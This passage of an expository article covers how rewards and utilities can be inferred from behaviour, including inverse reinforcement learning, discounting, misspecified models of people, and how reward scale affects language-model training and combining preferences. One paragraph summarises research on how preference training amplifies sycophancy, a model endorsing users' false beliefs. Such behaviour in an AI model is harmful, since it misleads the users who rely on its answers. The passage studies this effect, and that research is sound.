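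A wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions. If the reward depends only on the state but the analyst assumes that staying has zero reward, the analyst will predict that the agent moves from A 98 percent of the time when actions sometimes fail, while the true figure is 75 percent. Whether the error matters depends on what changes, as the following predictions for the original environment show.

| Reward for moving from A | A and B equally valuable | B worth 10 more than A | Staying pays 0 | Only the state matters |
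|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Increased by 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Halved | 80.5% | 96.3% | 53.1% | 80% |

Adding 1 to the same entry of each reward function leaves the differences between them unchanged and still only potential shaping, so the predictions agree. Halving the reward has a different effect in each column, because the rewards being halved are −0.22, −9.22, 13.86 and 0. It makes moving from A more attractive in the first two columns and less attractive in the third, and has no effect in the fourth.

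Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when predictions about the effects of a change don't depend on the anchor. They don't depend on it when the change adds a known amount to payoffs, as earlier economists had shown, or removes an action without also changing the states or transitions. They generally do when the change raises or lowers payoffs by a percentage, alters transition probabilities, or gives one group of agents another group's payoffs.

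One of their examples is a model of firms entering and leaving a market. Firms pay an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each period, and recover a scrap value when they leave. Analysts usually set one of these to zero because data on them are rare. If they set the fixed cost to zero, the model overstates the profit from operating, so its estimates of entry costs and scrap values must be too high to explain why some firms stay out and others leave. The model then overstates the size of a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, and predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to exploit it. If analysts set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may go in the wrong direction.

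They also re-examined a study of American farmland that had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. A field's resale price indicates its value to its owner, which choices don't reveal. They used these prices to reject the assumption that those costs were zero. The original and corrected models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions if replanting became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

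Analysts who don't trust any anchor can report a range of predictions instead. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because few predictions of interest have a single answer. In the two-state example with actions that sometimes fail, the original behaviour is consistent with a probability of moving from A anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the analyst assumes that moving and staying differ in immediate reward by at most 1, the range shrinks to between 71 and 79 percent. This assumption is weaker than an exact anchor and may be easier to defend.

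### Assuming that only the state matters

Another way to get an answer from one environment is to assume the reward doesn't depend on the action. In the example, moving from A and staying there then have the same immediate reward, so B must again be worth 1.54 more than A, and B's reward is higher by the same amount.

Unlike the anchor, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state can be tested. If it holds, the agent's choices in B must imply the same difference in value. If the agent stayed in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, its choices there would imply a difference of 0.45, and no such reward would fit. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because other rewards always fit as well.

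Cao and colleagues show when a reward that depends only on the state is unique up to a constant. If each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is unique when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if there is some state where the agent can choose either as its next state. The chessboard fails this condition too, because the agent never has a choice between a black square and a white one. Rolland and colleagues note that the same mathematical condition determines whether observing the agent under two discount factors identifies a reward that also depends on the action. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can thus replace observing the agent under a second discount factor.

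Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Justin Fu and colleagues, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learning agent's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that even perfect training gives the classifier only the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly. The split recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and the states are suitably linked.

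The various approaches compare as follows, assuming unlimited data.

| Evidence | Assumption about noise | Assumption about the reward | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficiently different environments | Known scale | Depends on state and action | A constant |
| The same | Same unknown scale in both | Depends on state and action | A constant and the scale |
| Environments chosen by the experimenter | No noise | Depends on the state only | A constant and the scale |
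| One environment | Known distribution | One action's reward known in each state | Nothing |
| One environment with linked states | Known scale | Depends on the state only | A constant |

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can remove even the ambiguity about an added constant. In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. No weighted sum of these has the same nonzero value in every state and for every action, so adding a constant would break the assumption, and the weights were fully identified.

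### Estimation with limited data

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the data identify the weights on a set of features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning concerned how well the fitted reward explains behaviour, and improved only in proportion to 1/√n. No method can do much better than the 1/n rate if the outcomes of actions are certain and the model is correct.

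They avoid non-uniqueness by assuming that every change in the weights affects behaviour. If some changes don't, the result applies only to what remains after ignoring them. Their error measure also counts a change as small if it barely affects behaviour, so a fast rate doesn't help an observer separate rewards that predict nearly the same choices, such as those in the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89.

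Estimates that use an anchor have a different problem when actions have uncertain outcomes. Kang explains that a natural way to fit the values is to minimise the squared error in the equation linking each state to the next, but this also penalises random variation in the next state's value. The resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data. Two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state would remove it, but a log of past behaviour usually records only one. Kang presents an estimator from 2025 that corrects the bias.

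For a trained language model, an observer can't usefully vary the transitions, since choosing a word always adds it to the text. But the observer can compare the model with the original it was trained from. Suppose training maximised the average reward minus β times the average natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's trained probability to its original probability. At the optimum, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of that ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. If training raised one answer's probability from 1 to 4 percent and left another answer to the same prompt at 2 percent, the first answer's reward is 1.39β higher. Like the zero points of a reward model, these constants never affect the model's answers, so retraining with a different β wouldn't reveal them.

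All these comparisons between environments require the agent to find the best policy in each one. Whatever reward its developers used, a trained model that keeps its old behaviour in new environments would look like the agent in the first column of the tables, which behaves the same everywhere.

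## What if the agent does not maximise the reward?

The envelope theorem requires the agent to be at an optimum. If the shopper chooses badly, the changes they make to their purchases when a price changes have a first-order effect on utility, and Roy's quotient no longer equals demand. Inferring a reward also becomes harder, because the observer has to use the same behaviour to work out both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it.

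### A shopper who spends too much on one good

The shopper with $100, prices of $2 and $5, and utility √(x₁x₂) would do best to spend half their income on each good. If they always spend 60 percent on good 1 instead, they buy 30 units of good 1 and 8 of good 2, for a utility of √240, or 15.49. A rise in the price of good 1 lowers this utility at a rate of 3.87 per dollar, and extra income raises it at a rate of 0.155 per dollar. Roy's identity divides the first rate by the second and gives 25 units of good 1, but the shopper buys 30.

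To see where the other 5 units went, suppose the price of good 1 rises by one cent and the shopper gets 30 cents, enough to keep buying the same things. They now buy 0.06 fewer units of good 1 and 0.024 more of good 2. Each change amounts to 12 cents at the old prices. But the shopper already has too much of good 1, so another unit is worth only $1.67 to them, while another unit of good 2 is worth $6.25. By switching, they lose 10 cents of value from good 1 and gain 15 cents from good 2, so the price rise costs them 25 cents, not 30. In McFadden's derivation of Roy's identity, this gain from switching appears as the change in purchases multiplied by the first-order condition for the best bundle, which is zero only at the optimum.

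Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, give a version of Roy's identity that allows for such mistakes. Let v be the utility the shopper actually gets, and let τᵢ be the price of good i minus what one more unit is worth to the shopper in dollars. Then

(∂v/∂pⱼ) / (∂v/∂m) = −xⱼ − Σᵢ τᵢσᵢⱼ

where σᵢⱼ are the entries of the Slutsky matrix. For a maximiser, every τᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to Roy's identity. Here τ is 0.33 for good 1 and −1.25 for good 2, and the formula gives −30 + 5 = −25. Farhi and Gabaix note that τ doesn't depend on the scale of utility. The division therefore still removes the arbitrary scale, but not the effect of the mistake.

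That effect can reverse the sign of Roy's quotient. In an example that Farhi and Gabaix take from Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, a smoker buys one $5 pack of cigarettes a day and ignores $10.50 of the future health costs of each pack. If the price rises by a dollar, they smoke 0.14 packs less a day. They lose $1 a day but avoid $1.47 in costs they had ignored, so they gain 47 cents. Roy's quotient would put their demand at −0.47 packs a day.

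The shopper who spends 60 percent of their $100 on good 1 could get the same utility for $97.98 by dividing their spending optimally. They lose only about $2, yet they buy 20 percent more of good 1 than a maximiser would. Utility is nearly flat around its maximum, so someone can choose quite differently from a maximiser and lose very little.

Their purchases don't reveal the mistake either. Someone with the utility function x₁^0.6 x₂^0.4 would buy exactly the same things at all prices and incomes, and for that function Roy's identity correctly gives 30.

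For agents that choose noisily, the envelope result depends on counting the noise as part of what the agent wants. Suppose someone chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 with a noise scale of 1, and so takes the better option 73 percent of the time. If their value includes the entropy bonus, that value rises at a rate of 0.73, the choice probability, as the better reward increases. If the noise consists of mistakes and only the reward counts, the rate is 0.93, because a higher reward also makes the mistakes rarer.

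### Separating the reward from the planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models behaviour as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R, where a planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, so any reward can explain any behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

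The five pairs below are compatible with the manager who keeps a sound engine and replaces a worn one. The last column shows what an assistant would do if it maximised the inferred reward.

| Planner | Keep sound | Replace sound | Keep worn | Replace worn | Assistant's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Same as the manager's |
| Minimises the discounted total | −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Replace the engine every year |
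| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Same as the manager's |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Replace sound engines, keep worn ones |

The second row is the most troubling, because the assistant would follow the worst possible policy under the reward in the first row. An agent that minimises −R acts the same in every environment as one that maximises R, so more observations wouldn't distinguish them, even from the experiments that can identify a maximiser's reward.

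Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that in any reasonable programming language there is a small constant c such that

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

where −p is the planner that treats each reward as its negative. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the two explanations are about equally simple. One may be slightly shorter, but which one depends on the programming language and not on anything the person did.

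They also show that, for any policy, the last three pairs in the table are within c of the simplest compatible pair. A program can run any compatible pair to obtain the policy, then build each of the three in a few more steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because a long description of human reasoning could still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour if people really do reason that way. The three artificial pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, but this wouldn't affect the result about reversed signs.

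### Assumptions that can settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, which no observation of behaviour can supply. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. Even a weak assumption can help. For example, assuming that people do better by their own reward than they would by choosing at random excludes the manager who minimises reward, but not the one who only cares about following a fixed rule.

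Knowing how people reason can narrow the possibilities further. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward, and reported significant practical difficulties.

People also say what they want and admit to mistakes, but speaking is itself behaviour, so using this evidence requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. Their judgements can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

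Roy's identity also relies on a normative assumption. If we replace the indirect utility function v by −v, both derivatives change sign and the quotient stays the same. The identity therefore fits someone who minimises −u as well as someone who maximises u.

Economists exclude the minimiser by assuming that more income is better. Offering the shopper an extra dollar wouldn't test this assumption, because a shopper who minimises −u would also accept it, to make −u lower. The division in Roy's identity cancels the sign of utility along with its scale, so the model has to assume the sign because it can't be inferred from the data.

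### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Suppose an observer assumes that the agent chooses according to a rule f, while it really follows a different rule g. If the true reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and infers some reward R with f(R) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

where ≡ means that two rewards are equivalent for the observer's purpose. They also require that f can explain every policy g produces, and that f leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct. In words, the wrong model must always lead to a reward that is as good as the true one.

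How wrong the assumed model of the agent can be depends on how accurate the inferred reward must be. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality or entropy regularisation can have the wrong noise scale but no other error. If the reward only has to give the right best policies, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Assuming that the agent always takes a best action allows no error in either case.

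For example, suppose the manager takes the better action 90 percent of the time in each state, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a noise scale of 1 infers that every mistake loses 2.2. In fact, replacing a sound engine loses 8 and keeping a worn one loses 2. The inferred reward identifies the best policy correctly but ranks some other policies in the wrong order. It ranks replacing all worn engines and a quarter of sound ones above never replacing any, although the true values of these policies are 12.6 and 14.7 respectively.

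Skalse and Abate also prove that if f is unaffected by potential shaping with a discount factor γ₁, and g is the same rule with a different discount factor γ₂, then f is not robust to g in either sense, unless actions never affect the next state. The standard models are therefore not robust to any error in the discount factor, however small. The same is true of errors about where actions lead, if rewards can depend on the next state.

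The reason is that shaping which doesn't affect the agent can matter a great deal to the observer. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. Shaping the reward with the agent's own discount factor doesn't change its behaviour, so the observer draws the same conclusion before and after. But if the potential is 1,000 in B and zero in A, then at 0.89 the shaped reward is equivalent to the original plus 10 for every arrival in B. The two rewards can then have different best policies at 0.89, and when they do, the observer's conclusion must be wrong for one of them. Smaller potentials cause smaller errors, so the result is less worrying if the observer knows that rewards can't be very large.

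*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) measures the size of the error instead. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and compare the assumed and true choice probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They show that when the agent has a continuous range of actions, the true policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in KL divergence and still lead to a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. To construct such a policy, they change the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer happens to record, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

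Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, by at least a constant c, in every direction as the reward parameters change. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so improving the model of human behaviour lowers the limit on the error in proportion. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. Potential shaping leaves every choice probability unchanged, so there is no curvature in that direction and c can't be positive. The assumption therefore excludes the ambiguity that causes the trouble with discount factors. It is plausible only for a restricted family of rewards, such as weighted sums of a few features. Hong and colleagues also found, in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, that small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward, including with demonstrations from real people.

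Larger errors about how the agent chooses can be serious. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond that limit. An observer who assumes the person planned further ahead concludes that the distant reward isn't much larger.

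The observer can also be wrong about what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of someone who picks peanuts at a supermarket that has run out of cashews. A robot that assumes cashews were available may wrongly conclude that the person prefers peanuts. In the most extreme case the paper considers, the robot believes that the person made the worst possible choice for their true reward, so its estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite reward.

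### Preferences that change with time

The standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces the weight on a reward by the same factor. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t periods has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the difference with an example about a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

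Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. After the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Any discounting other than exponential can lead to such reversals.

People can act on preferences like these in several ways. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing.

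Skalse and Abate prove that a noisy naïve or sophisticated agent reveals its reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. Let d(t) be the weight the agent gives to a reward after t periods, and take any environment that ends after a limited number of steps and where the agent has some influence over the next state. They show that if d(1)/d(0) ≠ γ, then for every reward R₁ there is a reward R₂ that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. So an observer can't work out what someone would do if they discounted exponentially, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how they actually discount.

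The gym shows why. Both people in this table are naïve, with k = 1 and a noise scale of 1:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Probability of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of going home after buying | 73% | 73% |
| Best plan if γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

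To help, an assistant would have to encourage one of them to exercise and leave the other alone, but the two make the same choices. Their choices could differ in another environment. If the gym sold only contracts that forced the buyer to exercise, the first person would sign 73 percent of the time and the second 62 percent.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Calling one of these plans best assumes a standard for what is good for the person. McFadden distinguishes decision utility, which a consumer maximises when choosing, from experienced utility, which describes how well things turn out for them. Enough data on choices can reveal decision utility, up to the usual transformations, but may reveal nothing about experienced utility.

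McFadden lists several reasons why the two can differ. People may misunderstand a product, misjudge probabilities, act on a whim, fail to foresee an addiction, or make errors in maximising. Their well-being may also depend on things they don't choose, such as public goods.

The shopper who spends 60 percent on good 1 may simply like it more. Or they may like both goods equally but overlook a tax, added at the till, that makes up a third of the price of good 1. They would then act as if good 1 cost $1.33 instead of $2, and would buy the same 30 units of good 1 and 8 of good 2. An assistant that assumed the purchases reflected the shopper's tastes would keep buying these amounts, which wastes about $2 of the shopper's $100 if they overlooked the tax. An assistant that changed the purchases to 25 and 10 would waste about as much if the shopper preferred good 1. Printing the full price on the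 label would show which shopper it was, since only the one who had overlooked the tax would change what they buy.

McFadden thinks errors about products and probabilities can be corrected in principle. In one of his examples, people's choices of health insurance reveal the medical costs they expect. An analyst can compare these with actual costs to estimate how much people lose through their mistakes. He is much less optimistic about unstable tastes and flawed maximising, where there may be no reliable link between what people choose and how well off they are.

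If people are well informed and can insure themselves against bad outcomes, he thinks there is a case for respecting their choices rather than using experienced utility as the standard, partly because compensating them afterwards could make them careless. But he warns economists to be very cautious about using decision utility to measure well-being when they need psychological factors beyond ordinary maximisation to explain behaviour.

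Likewise, an inferred reward may predict someone's choices perfectly, but treating it as their good also assumes that their choices serve them well. One way to check that assumption would be to ask people directly about their experienced utility, but McFadden wrote in 2017 that no established experimental designs existed for this.

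## When does the missing scale matter?

The missing scale is harmless when an inferred reward is used only for ranking. Other uses average or add rewards, so a change in spacing or units can change the outcome. The table lists four common uses in order of how much information about the reward they require.

| Use of the reward | What the numbers have to get right |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best of several sampled answers | The ranking of answers to one prompt |
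| Training a model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour | Differences in reward, relative to the weight of the penalty |
| Combining rewards for several aims | Differences for each aim, and how the units compare |
| Combining rewards for several people | Differences for each person, and how one person's unit compares with another's |

### Selecting answers and training on scores

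Suppose a language model gives each of three answers to a prompt a third of the time, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 2, it returns the top answer unless both draws are other answers, so the probability is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 4 leaves this probability the same because the ranking doesn't change.

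Penalised training maximises the model's average score minus a weight w times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. At the exact optimum, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp( r(y) / w )

where π₀(y) is the answer's original probability and r(y) is its score. With w = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the three answers relative weights of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the top answer's probability is 7.4/11.1 = 0.67. Raising its score to 4 increases its weight to 54.6 and its probability to 0.94.

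| Scores | Top answer, best of two | Top answer, trained with w = 1 | Top answer, trained with w = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight, because the formula contains only the ratio of score to weight. An arbitrary unit therefore doesn't matter if the developer tunes the weight afterwards. But no weight makes scores of 0, 1 and 2 act like 0, 1 and 4, because the gaps between scores are equal in the first set, while in the second set one gap is three times the other.

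The spacing between rewards can decide whether training makes a fault more or less common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that penalised training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief on a given prompt exactly when exp(r/w) is higher on average for the original model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. Best-of-n selection has a similar condition, with exp(r/w) replaced by a power of the answer's quantile, the share of the original model's answers that score no higher.

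For example, suppose a model has four equally likely answers. Two agree with the user and score 0 and 3. The other two correct the user and score 2 each. Training with w = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 59 percent. If the top score is 2.2 instead of 3, the ranking stays the same, but training lowers the share to 40 percent. Best-of-three selection gives 59 percent in both cases.

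Some kinds of training need only the ranking of the rewards. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n selection, using an objective that stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards. However, some selection methods, such as soft best-of-n sampling, depend on the spacing between rewards. Soft best-of-n sampling draws several answers and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r/w). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates this method to penalised training.

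### Combining rewards for different aims

Developers often train a model for several aims at once, such as accuracy and brevity, by adding up a reward for each. Doubling only the accuracy reward makes the model give up more brevity for the same gain in accuracy, so developers need to know how to scale the two rewards relative to each other. They can't learn this from comparisons that each concern only one aim.

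Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up each answer's separate rewards before this step loses information. Suppose an answer can earn one point for accuracy and one for correct formatting. If one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns one point, the rescaled rewards are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the better answer earns both points.

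Their method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer earns both points. It consistently outperformed GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percent for one small model.

Rescaling also sets how much accuracy counts relative to brevity, and this depends on the other answers in the group. If five of ten answers are correct, the accuracy reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a correct answer scores 1/0.5 = 2 points higher than an incorrect one. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the difference is 3.3 points. If half the answers in each group are short, a short answer scores 2 points higher than a long one in both. Accuracy then counts as much as brevity on the easier question and 1.7 times as much on the harder one.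 These weights may be a reasonable default, but they come from the spread of rewards in each group rather than from anyone's preferences.

Developers can weight rewards to express their priorities. Liu and colleagues found that this often fails when one aim is much easier than the others, because the model concentrates on the easy aim whatever the weights. They got better results by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold.

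Developers of image generators face the same problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a score for how much people like an image with a checklist for whether it matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved the checklist score by 10.5 percent and the preference score by 3.5 percent. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also rescales each reward separately, and adds a veto to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

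*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in two other methods. Adding ranks instead of scores avoids mismatched units but discards the size of differences. Min–max normalisation, which maps the lowest score for each aim to 0 and the highest to 1, is sensitive to outliers. The following example shows how much one outlier can matter.

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Sum of raw scores | Min–max sum without D | Min–max sum with D |
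|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −9 | −9 | | 0 |

A wins on raw scores because accuracy has the larger unit. B wins after min–max normalisation, unless the group includes D, which is terrible by both measures. D stretches the range of style scores so much that the normalised differences in style between the other answers almost disappear, and A wins again.

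*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, also uses min–max normalisation but multiplies the results instead of adding them, so a high score for one aim can't make up for a very low score for another. Changing the unit of one aim multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the method doesn't need an exchange rate between aims. The order does depend on each aim's zero point, which min–max normalisation sets at the lowest score in the group.

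### Comparing gains between people

Suppose a town has to choose between two plans. A rich resident would pay up to $100 to have plan A instead of plan B, and a poor resident would pay up to $10 for the reverse. These amounts are each person's gain in utility divided by their marginal utility of income, the same division Roy's identity uses. Adding them up favours plan A by $90.

This weights people by their willingness to pay. A gain in utils equals the amount a person would pay for it multiplied by their marginal utility of income. Plan B therefore produces the larger total gain if a dollar is worth more than ten times as much to the poor resident. Suppose the rich resident has 20 times the income. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their income, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to the poor resident, so plan B is better. If utility is the square root of income, a dollar is worth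 only 4.5 times as much, so plan A is better.

Purchases can't show which is right. Choices between gambles could show how quickly each resident's marginal utility falls as their income rises. But multiplying one resident's utility function by 1,000 wouldn't change their choices, so comparing the two residents would still require an assumption, for example that equal incomes give them equal utility.

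If the rich resident paid the poor one $50, both would prefer plan A with the payment to plan B. The money total shows that such a payment is possible, but not that anyone will make it.

### McFadden's Market Compensating Equivalent

McFadden's Market Compensating Equivalent (MCE) divides the whole change in utility between two situations by the marginal utility of income in the first. He recommends it for calculating compensation for past harm, such as when buyers overpaid because of a price-fixing agreement. In that case, the first situation is what actually happened, and the second is what would have happened without the harm.

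The compensating and equivalent variations assume that people receive money before they choose. The buyers made their choices without that money, so McFadden argues for comparing those choices with the ones they would have made at the same income and fair prices. He thinks the MCE also suits studies that ask only whether compensation would be possible in principle. The MCE is easier to calculate than the two variations because it doesn't require solving an equation.

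The main objection is still that the MCE depends on which version of the utility function the analyst uses. McFadden considers the MCE unambiguous if the marginal utility of income in the actual situation doesn't change with income. Suppose the shopper with $100 paid $8 for good 1 and would have paid $2 without the agreement. That condition selects their square-root utility function, which gives an MCE of $100. In this example, fixing the scale removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the MCE equal to one of Hicks's older measures, the extra income the shopper would need at a price of $8 to be as well off as they would have been at $2.

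Adding MCEs across people raises the problem of the two residents again. McFadden considers equal weights appropriate if society has already made every desirable and feasible income transfer, so that an extra dollar has the same social value whoever receives it. He also warns that the totals may not rank policies consistently.

### Choosing a common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when people's utilities share a unit. They define a unit by a change that anyone can describe without referring to preferences, such as an extra loaf of bread or a 1 percent increase in everything a person consumes. A utility function is in that unit if the change always adds the same amount to it. Several people's utilities are comparable if the same change serves as the unit for all of them.

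In one of their examples, a government can tax either of two goods to raise the same small amount of revenue. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their income on good 1. The table shows the households' total loss per unit of revenue. Its first row is the extra amount they pay.

| Unit | Loss from taxing good 1 | Loss from taxing good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money at current prices | 1 | 1 |
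| Money at reference prices, with good 1 twice as expensive as good 2 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| A proportional increase in all consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The choice of tax depends entirely on the unit, because the richest household buys most of good 1 and each unit gives that household's money a different weight. Taxing good 1 looks better under the proportional unit, which gives the richest household's money half as much weight as that of the other households. If the reference prices are used instead, the richest household's money gets the most weight and taxing good 2 looks better.

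Caradonna and Raines show that the utilities behind the middle row have no common unit, even though all three are measured in money at the same reference prices, and they call the sum incoherent. They say that when several common units are possible, choosing one requires further economic or ethical considerations. They find that three well-known ways of combining people's preferences over gambles differ only in this choice: adding expected utilities, adding them after giving everyone the same range, and multiplying them.

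### Paying in utility instead of money

Stuart Armstrong's post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* measures payment in utility instead of money. It describes a game with two outcomes in which a player can give up some of their own utility to switch from one outcome to the other. Dividing the player's utility function by the most they would give up removes its arbitrary unit. Different pairs of outcomes produce different standard normalisations.

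Suppose Anna and Ben have to choose between X, Y and Z. Anna wants X and considers Y and Z equally bad. Ben considers X bad, and Y and Z equally good. If each of them has a utility of 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one before normalisation, the totals are:

| Normalisation | Switch that each person pays for | Total for X | Total for Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | From an enemy deciding to deciding themselves | 1 | 1 |
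| Mean–max | From a random choice to deciding themselves | 1.5 | 3 |
| Min–mean | From an enemy deciding to a random choice | 3 | 1.5 |

A random choice already gives Ben a good option two times out of three, so choosing for himself would be worth little more to him. Dividing his gains by this small value makes them look large. If Y and Z were two descriptions of the same option, merging them would make all three methods give a tie.

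Armstrong notes that the framework doesn't cover methods based on the square of utility, such as dividing by the standard deviation, which Whitfill and Slocum did with their labellers' amounts. Armstrong also acknowledges that normalising this way gives people a reason to lie about their utilities, but says bargaining can't avoid this problem.

One commenter asked what paying utility means. Another replied that it means accepting a worse outcome outside the game to get a better one inside it. That would give the payment a meaning, but the result would then depend on what else the person could give up, much as willingness to pay money depends on wealth. If the payment is the difference in utility between the two outcomes, the method gives everyone the same stake by definition. With only two plans to choose between, the rich and poor residents would always tie, even if one of them barely cared.

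### Training one model for people who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reward ranks answers by their Borda score if the data are unlimited and the reward function is unrestricted. An answer's Borda score is its average probability of winning against another answer drawn at random.

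Borda scores count wins but ignore their size. Suppose 55 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks first. The developer then adds C, a copy of B with slightly worse wording, which everyone places just below B. B now beats C every time, which raises its average win rate to 72.5 percent, while A's stays at 55 percent. A trivial difference in wording therefore makes the fitted reward rank B first.

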